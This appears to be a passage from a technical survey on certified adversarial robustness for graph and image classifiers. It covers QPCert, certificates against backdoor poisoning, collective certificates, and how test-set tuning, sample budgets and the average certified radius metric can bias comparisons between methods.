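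This is a certificate of form (3), and it passes the recomputation test for changes to features. It can cover changes at many nodes at once, including test nodes. A mixed-integer program usually gets much harder to solve as the number of 0-or-1 variables grows, but QPCert needs only two per labelled node. A two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labelled nodes and 1,215 unlabelled ones therefore needs 40. The method suits graphs with few labels, and would be far harder to apply to an image dataset with tens of thousands of labelled images.

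Gosch and colleagues obtained useful certificates even when the attacker could slightly alter every labelled node. When the attacker could alter only unlabelled nodes, they compared graph networks with an ordinary network that ignores edges and so never uses unlabelled nodes in training. For small changes, nearly all the graph networks still had higher certified accuracy, so the benefit of using edges outweighed the added exposure to attack.

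QPCert's guarantee is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and holds with high probability for wide finite ones. Its certificates are also looser for larger changes, where the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under an actual attack widens. Gosch and colleagues suggest that this happens because QPCert bounds each similarity separately, so the program can combine values that no single altered graph would produce.

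In May 2026, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* introduced a more general formulation that treats training and prediction as one function J(D, x), where D is the training data and x the test input. The function is (R, ρ)-robust if its output stays the same whenever D changes by at most R and x by at most ρ. A backdoor attack makes both changes, for example by planting a pattern in training images and then adding it to a test image.

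The method adds randomness to training and to prediction, then uses differential privacy to bound their combined effect. For given ε and δ, the probability of any outcome before the attack is at most e^ε times its probability afterwards, plus δ. Suppose ε = 0.5, δ = 0.01, and the only two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before the attack. The top class then keeps a probability of at least (0.9 − 0.01)/e^0.5, or about 0.54, after the attack, so it still wins. With ε = 0.6, this lower bound would be 0.49, which is too low to guarantee that the top class wins.

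The 2026 method combines the two stages numerically using their privacy profiles, which are curves giving the smallest valid δ for every ε. This gives a stronger guarantee than the simplest method, which adds the stages' values of ε and δ. Adaptive Randomized Smoothing also combines guarantees for successive steps, but this is practical mainly when all the steps use the same simple noise, such as Gaussian noise. Privacy profiles can combine Gaussian noise at prediction with quite different randomness in training.

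The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, not graphs. On a transductive graph, D and x overlap, so one altered node would count as a change to both. It would also change the values that its neighbours receive during training, and R would have to allow for all of these changes. The formulation looks more promising for separate images. If a developer trains on a test batch and counts an altered test image as a change to both D and x, the certificate could in principle cover the updated weights, which ordinary smoothing certificates cannot. Training would be noisier, though, and accuracy would probably be lower.

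### One attack budget for all test nodes

The certificates above concern whether an attacker can change one particular prediction, but a user may also want to know how many predictions an attacker could change at once. The simplest method, certifying each node separately and counting the successes, is too pessimistic because it lets the attacker use the whole budget on node 2 and then again on node 3, although all the predictions come from the same graph.

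Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) correct this in *Collective Robustness Certificates* with a lower bound on the number of predictions that stay the same under any single altered graph. This collective certificate improves on earlier ones because a change to the graph can affect only nearby nodes.

Suppose a graph has six test nodes, and each node's own certificate holds if one feature in its neighbourhood changes, but not if two do. The attacker may change four features in the whole graph.

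- Counting separate certificates gives zero, because four changes near any one node would exceed what its certificate allows.
- If the six neighbourhoods do not overlap, the attacker needs two changes for each node and can affect at most two nodes. At least four predictions stay the same.
- If the nodes form three pairs, and both nodes in a pair have the same neighbourhood, two changes can affect both. The attacker can then affect four nodes, and only two predictions are certain to stay the same.

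For a real graph, a program finds the attacker's best way to divide the budget. Let T be the set of test nodes, b_m the number of features changed at node m, r the total budget, and pₙ the smallest number of changes that node n's own certificate does not cover. The variable tₙ is 1 if node n loses its certificate and 0 otherwise. The program is to

minimise |T| − Σ tₙ, subject to Σ b_m ≤ r and, for every n, (the sum of b_m over n's neighbourhood) ≥ pₙtₙ.

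Exact solutions take too long to compute on large graphs. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore allow fractions, as if an attacker could change half a feature. This gives the attacker more options, so the resulting count cannot exceed the exact one and remains valid.

On Cora-ML, separate certificates could guarantee half the predictions against at most 6 deleted features, while the collective certificate could guarantee half against 39. On Citeseer, the average number of deletions covered rose from 7 to 352. This average weights each budget by the share of nodes certified at that budget, so a small group of nodes still certified at very large budgets can raise it considerably. The budget also applies to the whole graph, and 352 deletions are only one for every six nodes. With Zügner and Günnemann's certificates for the individual nodes, the average for added features rose from 17 to 971, and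 each calculation took 0.39 seconds.

The advantage disappears if the attacker can add edges freely, because any two nodes can then become neighbours and every change could affect every node. It also disappears when all predictions depend on the whole input and each has an ordinary certified ball around it. An attacker with budget ε can then reach the edge of every ball of radius up to ε at once. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger et al., 2022) addresses this second case by using different noise for different predictions. When a network labels every pixel of a picture, for example, the method adds little noise near the pixels in question and more far away. The certificates then tolerate larger changes in distant regions, and an attacker must again divide the budget.

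A collective certificate can legitimately use the test set because it does not change the classifier. It uses the test nodes and their neighbourhoods only to count how many predictions one attack can affect. The test nodes share one attack budget because they belong to the same graph. The same calculation would not be justified for separate photographs if an attacker could perturb each one up to the full limit.

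In one respect, the guarantee is weaker than a certificate for each node. In the example without overlap, four of the six predictions will stay the same, but the attacker chooses which four. Someone who depends on the prediction for node 3 still needs a certificate for that node.

These collective certificates hold the weights constant, so they do not cover a graph that changed before training. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) removes this restriction for attackers who flip training labels. It describes wide networks in the same way as QPCert and gives both separate and collective certificates that include retraining. The calculation is feasible for graphs about the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer, roughly the largest size that exact certificates for fixed graph networks have reached.

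## Comparing methods fairly

Certified accuracies under guarantees (1) and (2) are not directly comparable, because guarantee (2) assumes that the attacker acts only after the defender has built the classifier. Even when two methods offer the same guarantee, the way researchers choose settings, allocate noise samples and average results can favour one of them. These choices often favour methods that use the test inputs, because these methods have more to adjust, but they can also favour the baseline.

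### Envelope curves

An envelope curve shows the best certified accuracy among several classifiers at each radius. The first three rows below are results from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* for one CIFAR-10 network at three constant noise levels. The fourth row is their envelope, the best of the three in each column. The last two rows are dual smoothing's results with the same network, before and after fine-tuning.

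| Classifier | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.25 | r = 1.75 | r = 2.0 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 7.32% | 4.89% | 2.15% |
| Envelope | 86.61% | 57.02% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 7.32% | 4.89% | 2.15% |
| Dual, original network | 68.34% | 41.28% | 29.01% | 12.73% | 4.73% | 3.54% | 1.83% |
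| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 8.83% | 6.65% | 3.14% |

No single classifier achieves all the results in the envelope row. The one that classifies 86.61% of the images correctly certifies none at radius 1.75, and the one that certifies 7.32% at that radius classifies fewer than half correctly at radius 0. Running all three and keeping the largest radius for each image would not be valid, because an attacker might change which classifier has the largest radius. The system would also have to certify the choice of classifier, as dual smoothing does.

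An envelope is still useful to a developer who knows how large the attacks will be. If they never exceed 0.5, the developer can use σ = 0.25 and get 57.02%. But the whole curve does not show the performance of one system.

Comparing one method's envelope with a single classifier from another method favours the method that gets the envelope. Alfarra and colleagues use envelopes for both constant and fitted noise, which is fairer, but neither curve then describes a deployable system. The remedy is to plot every classifier separately and mark the envelope as a reference.

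Dual smoothing also looks worse in the separate rows than it did in the comparison with Multiscale. At every radius in the table, at least one constant σ beats dual smoothing with the original network. After fine-tuning, dual smoothing beats all three constant levels from radius 1.75 upwards, but a constant σ of 0.5 is still better at the four smaller radii. The pattern is similar on ImageNet, where a constant σ of 0.5 has a certified accuracy of 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1, against 60.6% and 48.0% for fine-tuned dual smoothing.

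The constant-noise classifiers in these comparisons were not fine-tuned, though fine-tuning would probably have improved them too. Dual smoothing combines 70% accuracy at radius 0 with some certificates beyond radius 1.75, and no constant noise level in the table achieves both. Whether this justifies the lower accuracy at intermediate radii depends on the radii a user needs.

The ACR should also describe a single classifier, and violations can sometimes be found with simple arithmetic. Certified accuracy never rises with the radius, so the area under the curve between two listed radii is at most the distance between them multiplied by the accuracy at the smaller one. For Alfarra and colleagues' fitted noise on CIFAR-10, these areas add up to at most about 0.72, even for a classifier that matched the best accuracy at every radius, but the reported ACR is 0.784. For networks trained to maximise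 the certified radius, the limit is about 0.80 and the reported ACR is 0.841.

These averages therefore cannot come from any single classifier used for the reported accuracies. Taking each image's best radius across several classifiers could produce such numbers, but the published formula is for a single classifier. The discrepancy makes the ACR gains hard to interpret, though it does not affect the reported gains in certified accuracy.

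### Settings chosen on the test set

Alfarra and colleagues say they chose the training noise level and the number of search steps, K, by cross-validation, but they name no separate validation images. If they made these choices on the test images, the comparison favours fitted noise, because constant noise had no K to tune and so fewer chances of a good result by luck.

The possible size of this advantage depends mainly on the number of test images. Suppose ten settings have the same true certified accuracy, about 48%, and their sampling errors are independent. With 10,000 test images, the best of the ten would score on average about 0.8 percentage points above its true accuracy. With 500 images, it would score about 3.4 points above. Real settings share the same images and often the same network, so their errors largely coincide and the bias is smaller.

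Selection therefore cannot explain the gain of 7.7 points at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet gains of 4.6 points at radius 0.5 and 3.2 at radius 0.75 are less certain. All of Alfarra and colleagues' ImageNet accuracies are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests they used 500 images.

Inductive methods can benefit from the same kind of selection. Dual smoothing uses a stronger version of one training penalty on CIFAR-10 and a weaker one on ImageNet, because each worked slightly better on that dataset. If these strengths were chosen using the test images, the reported scores are slightly too high as well, though the certificates remain valid.

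The remedy is to divide the labelled images before any tuning, choose every setting on one part, and report results on the other. Some settings can be chosen without labels. For example, Súkeník and colleagues suggest choosing the constant m in their nearest-neighbour rule from distances among the training images.

The baseline in Súkeník and colleagues' experiments may also have too little noise for a fair comparison. With m = 5, their rule gives most CIFAR-10 images more noise than the base level. The average σ is about 0.263 for a base of 0.25, and about 0.53 for a base of 0.5. A constant σ of 0.263 would raise the sampling ceiling from 0.95 to 1.00 without adapting to individual images, so part of the improvement over σ = 0.25 at large radii may come from the extra noise. Súkeník and colleagues themselves attribute the small loss of clean accuracy to the higher average. A constant σ set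 to that average is a better baseline.

### Choosing the noise and certifying with the same samples

Certifying an image at several noise levels and keeping the largest radius raises the chance of reporting a false certificate, just as retrying with fresh noise does. With three levels at α = 0.001 each, that chance can reach 0.003. A false certificate is also more likely to be the one kept, because overestimating p makes its radius larger.

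One of two simple corrections is to use α/3 at each level. With 10,000 noisy copies, this reduces the largest possible radius from 3.20σ to 3.16σ, a loss of just over 1%. With 100,000 copies, the loss is just under 1%.

The other correction is to choose the noise level with one set of samples and certify with a fresh set at the full α. Alfarra and colleagues do this, so their final estimates of p are sound. Neither correction turns guarantee (2) into guarantee (1) or (3).

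Both methods in a comparison should also use the same confidence interval. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* introduces a randomised version of the Clopper–Pearson interval that gives larger radii from the same votes. The standard interval is wider than necessary because only n + 1 vote counts are possible. The new version draws a random number W between 0 and 1 and uses it to interpolate between neighbouring bounds. If all 100,000 copies agree and W is 0.1, the radius is 3.91σ instead of 3.81σ. The gain is legitimate only if the developer draws W once, because redrawing it until the radius is large would again select for errors.

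### Unequal computation

A method that tries three noise levels, with 100,000 noisy copies of the input at each, uses 300,000 network evaluations. Comparing it with a constant-σ baseline that gets only 100,000 favours the first method, because using all 300,000 on a single estimate would raise the largest radius the baseline can certify from 3.81σ to 4.07σ.

Extra samples help some images much more than others. The table gives the certified radius for three vote shares at α = 0.001.

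| Share of copies in the top class | 10,000 copies | 100,000 copies | Loss with fewer copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.20σ | 3.81σ | 16% |
| 99% | 2.21σ | 2.29σ | 3% |
| 90% | 1.23σ | 1.26σ | 3% |

A developer can therefore skip most of the computation on images with divided votes and lose little certified radius. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* adapts the number of samples to each image for this reason. According to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), the method first computes a fairly loose interval for p from a small sample, then sets the full sample size by balancing it against the expected decline in radius. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, certification became more than three times as fast, and the certified radius fell by 0.05.

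The certificates remain valid if the developer uses a preliminary sample to choose each image's sample size and computes the final bound from fresh samples. Checking the running count and stopping as soon as the radius looks good would be invalid, because each check adds another chance of overestimating the radius.

A confidence sequence provides a bound after every sample, and the probability that any of these bounds is wrong is at most α, so the developer can validly check the results repeatedly during sampling. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems* describes one construction, in which the developer recomputes the bound whenever the number of samples reaches a power of two. The bound at 2ᵏ samples is allowed a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities add up to α. After 131,072 unanimous votes, the largest radius is 3.73σ, compared with 3.88σ for a sample size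 fixed in advance. In return, the developer can stop early when ten samples already show that certifying an image is hopeless, or continue when 100,000 are too few.

The number of samples can affect which method appears better at a particular radius. In the CIFAR-10 table above, σ = 0.5 certifies nothing at radius 1.75 because 10,000 copies limit it to 1.60. About 30,000 copies would raise the limit to 1.75, and 100,000 would raise it to 1.91. Some of dual smoothing's advantage at radius 1.75 may therefore come from the number of samples used. Dual smoothing takes 60% longer to run, but giving the constant level the same running time would allow only 16,000 copies and raise its limit to about 1.67, still below 1.75.

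Running times from separate papers are hard to compare directly, because the networks, graphics cards and sample sizes differ. Comparing each method with constant noise on the same machine is more informative. The times below are for certifying one CIFAR-10 image.

| Method | Noisy copies | Constant σ | Varying σ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarra and colleagues | 100,000 | 1.6 s | 1.8 s | 12% |
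| Súkeník and colleagues | 100,000 | about 15 s | 15–20 s | up to 33% |
| Multiscale | 10,000 | 14.07 s | 20.21 s | 44% |
| Dual smoothing | 10,000 | 14.07 s | 22.58 s | 60% |

These times do not include training or show how easily developers can divide the work among machines. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers rarely compare the computing resources that methods need, and ask them to report hardware requirements, running time and how far the work can be parallelized. Parallelism is especially relevant to memory-based certification, which has to add images to its memory one after another.

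Cullen and colleagues point to an annual competition in neural network verification as an example to follow. Its organisers specify the computing environment and measure success rates and running times. The competition covers methods that propagate bounds through a network, but not randomized smoothing.

### What the average certified radius rewards

The ACR summarises a curve in one number, but Sun and colleagues argue that it is a poor measure of robustness. They prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "ship" is right 10% of the time on a test set with ten equally common classes, and all its noisy votes are the same. With 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, each ship has a certified radius of 3.81σ, so the ACR is 0.381σ. At σ = 2.1 this is 0.80, more than the 0.784 that Alfarra and colleagues report for fitted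 noise. Raising σ further increases the ACR without limit, since noise cannot change the classifier's output.

Sun and colleagues also prove that the ACR is extremely sensitive to improvements on easy inputs, because the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the correct class's share, and Φ⁻¹ becomes very steep as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.995 on an easy image adds 0.25σ to its radius. Raising p from 0.45 to 0.55 on a hard image turns a wrong answer into a right one but adds only 0.13σ. A developer can therefore raise the ACR more easily by working on images that the classifier already gets right than by correcting its errors.

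A few very easy images can outweigh all the others. Suppose a test set has ten images. Classifier P gets all of them right, each with 76% of the votes. Classifier Q gets two right with unanimous votes and the other eight wrong.

| Classifier | Accuracy | ACR with 10,000 copies | ACR with 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 0.66σ | 0.69σ |
| Q | 20% | 0.64σ | 0.76σ |

With more samples, Q overtakes P even though neither classifier has changed. This is Sun and colleagues' third criticism, that ACR rankings depend strongly on the certification budget.

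Experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that these problems have affected real research. Existing training methods raised the ACR while consistently reducing robustness on hard inputs. To test whether focusing on easy inputs could explain the progress, the team discarded hard training images, weighted the rest using their approximate certified radii and optimised heavily for the easy ones. This was enough to achieve the best ACR then known on CIFAR-10, without training for robustness on the full data distribution.

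Fitting σ to each test image is particularly likely to give a method an advantage in comparisons by average certified radius (ACR). The search maximises each image's radius, and the radius grows most for images whose votes stay nearly unanimous under more noise. Those gains count in full towards the ACR, even if the classifier still gets every hard image wrong.

As an alternative, Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the distribution of p, the base classifier's accuracy on noisy copies of each image. This works well when σ is constant, because readers can calculate the radii for any number of samples. If σ varies, papers must report σ and p together for each image, since a p of 0.99 gives a radius of 0.58 at σ = 0.25 but 2.33 at σ = 1. For dual smoothing, they must also report the radius within which σ is constant. Reporting certified accuracy at several radii is simpler and avoids most of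 the problem. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which Sun co-wrote, does this for its main comparisons.

### The worst order of the test inputs

Reporting results for only one order of the test inputs favours a memory-based method, unless that order happens to be the worst one. Súkeník and colleagues ask for the worst result over all orders, but nobody can find it by trying every order, because the number of possible orders of 10,000 images has 35,660 digits.

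For a memory that stores a class, however, the worst case is often easy to bound. The researcher first certifies every image without the memory, which gives each one a class and a ball, then checks all pairs (about 50 million for 10,000 images) for balls that overlap but have different classes. An image that is in no such pair keeps its class and radius whatever order the images are processed in. This is because every ball the system stores lies inside an original ball of the same class, so no stored ball of another class can overlap the image's ball.

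If there are no clashes, all orders give the same score. Alfarra and colleagues found no clashes, so their results already meet the requirement. If 30 of 10,000 images clash and one order gives a certified accuracy of 47.8%, no order can give less than 47.5%. To get an exact answer, the researcher can divide the clashing images into groups linked by clashes and try all the orders within each group, which is only 120 orders for a group of five.

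Random shuffles are a weaker substitute because they show the typical variation but may miss a rare harmful order. They are the practical choice for defences that update their weights on test batches, because every image can affect every answer and no pairwise check can rule this out. The researcher should also vary which images share a batch. None of these calculations covers an attacker who submits new inputs designed to clash.

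### What a radius means to a user

Cullen and colleagues argue that a user can learn little about the risk from a radius alone. A ball of radius 2 could contain every other image in one dataset and none in another. They also consider the usual benchmarks, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, too narrow to predict performance elsewhere, and recommend choosing data that covers a wider range of possible inputs. Reporting the distances between test images along with the radii would be a useful first step. For memory-based methods, these distances also indicate whether clashes were possible on the benchmark.

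Their more fundamental objection is that published scores rely on true labels, which a deployed system does not have. Their example is a classifier that returns the same class everywhere with probability 0.75. At σ = 1, every input would have a certified radius of about 0.67, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Evaluations should include the share of test inputs that are misclassified with a certified radius of at least r. Suppose two methods both have a certified accuracy of 40% at radius 1. If the first also certifies wrong answers on 5% of inputs at that radius and the second on 20%, a certificate from the first is much more trustworthy. This figure is particularly informative for fitted noise, because the search can also enlarge the radii of wrong answers.

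Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. This seems too strong for an inductive certificate, which still rules out a change of class by any attacker who stays within the radius. They accept this but stress that the prediction may still be wrong. They also warn that attackers can use certificates as a guide to where no adversarial perturbation exists, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

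### What a report should state

Five pieces of information would let readers compare a method that uses the test inputs with one that does not:

1. What the defender knew, and when. The report should say whether the test inputs arrived clean or perturbed, singly or in batches, and before or after the classifier became final.
2. What the defender fitted to them. This includes weights, noise levels and stored regions, as well as any settings chosen by looking at test results.
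3. Which guarantee the radius supports, against how many perturbed inputs, and with what total failure probability after all choices of σ.
4. The computation per input, including the search, the number of noisy copies and any growing memory. Training or retraining costs should appear separately.
5. The results of an inductive baseline with equal freedom. It should have the same network, fine-tuning, number of settings to try and sampling budget.

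The following table applies the list to two methods on CIFAR-10.

| | Fitted σ with memory | Dual smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Known before the classifier is final | The current clean image and all earlier ones | No test inputs |
| Fitted to test inputs | σ and the stored regions | Nothing during certification |
| Guarantee | (2), for inputs that arrive after the clean image | (1) |
| Computation per image | 1.8 s against 1.6 s, plus a growing memory | 22.58 s against 14.07 s |
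| Constant-σ baseline | Same networks, but no equivalent of K to tune | Same original network, but no fine-tuning |

Giving the baseline equal freedom takes more care when a method trains on the test inputs, because the extra unlabelled data could help even if those images never appeared in the test. The baseline should receive the same number of unlabelled images from the same source, but not the test images. If the transductive method still does better, the advantage probably comes from knowing the test inputs. If the two perform equally well, developers can collect extra data in advance and offer the stronger guarantee (1).
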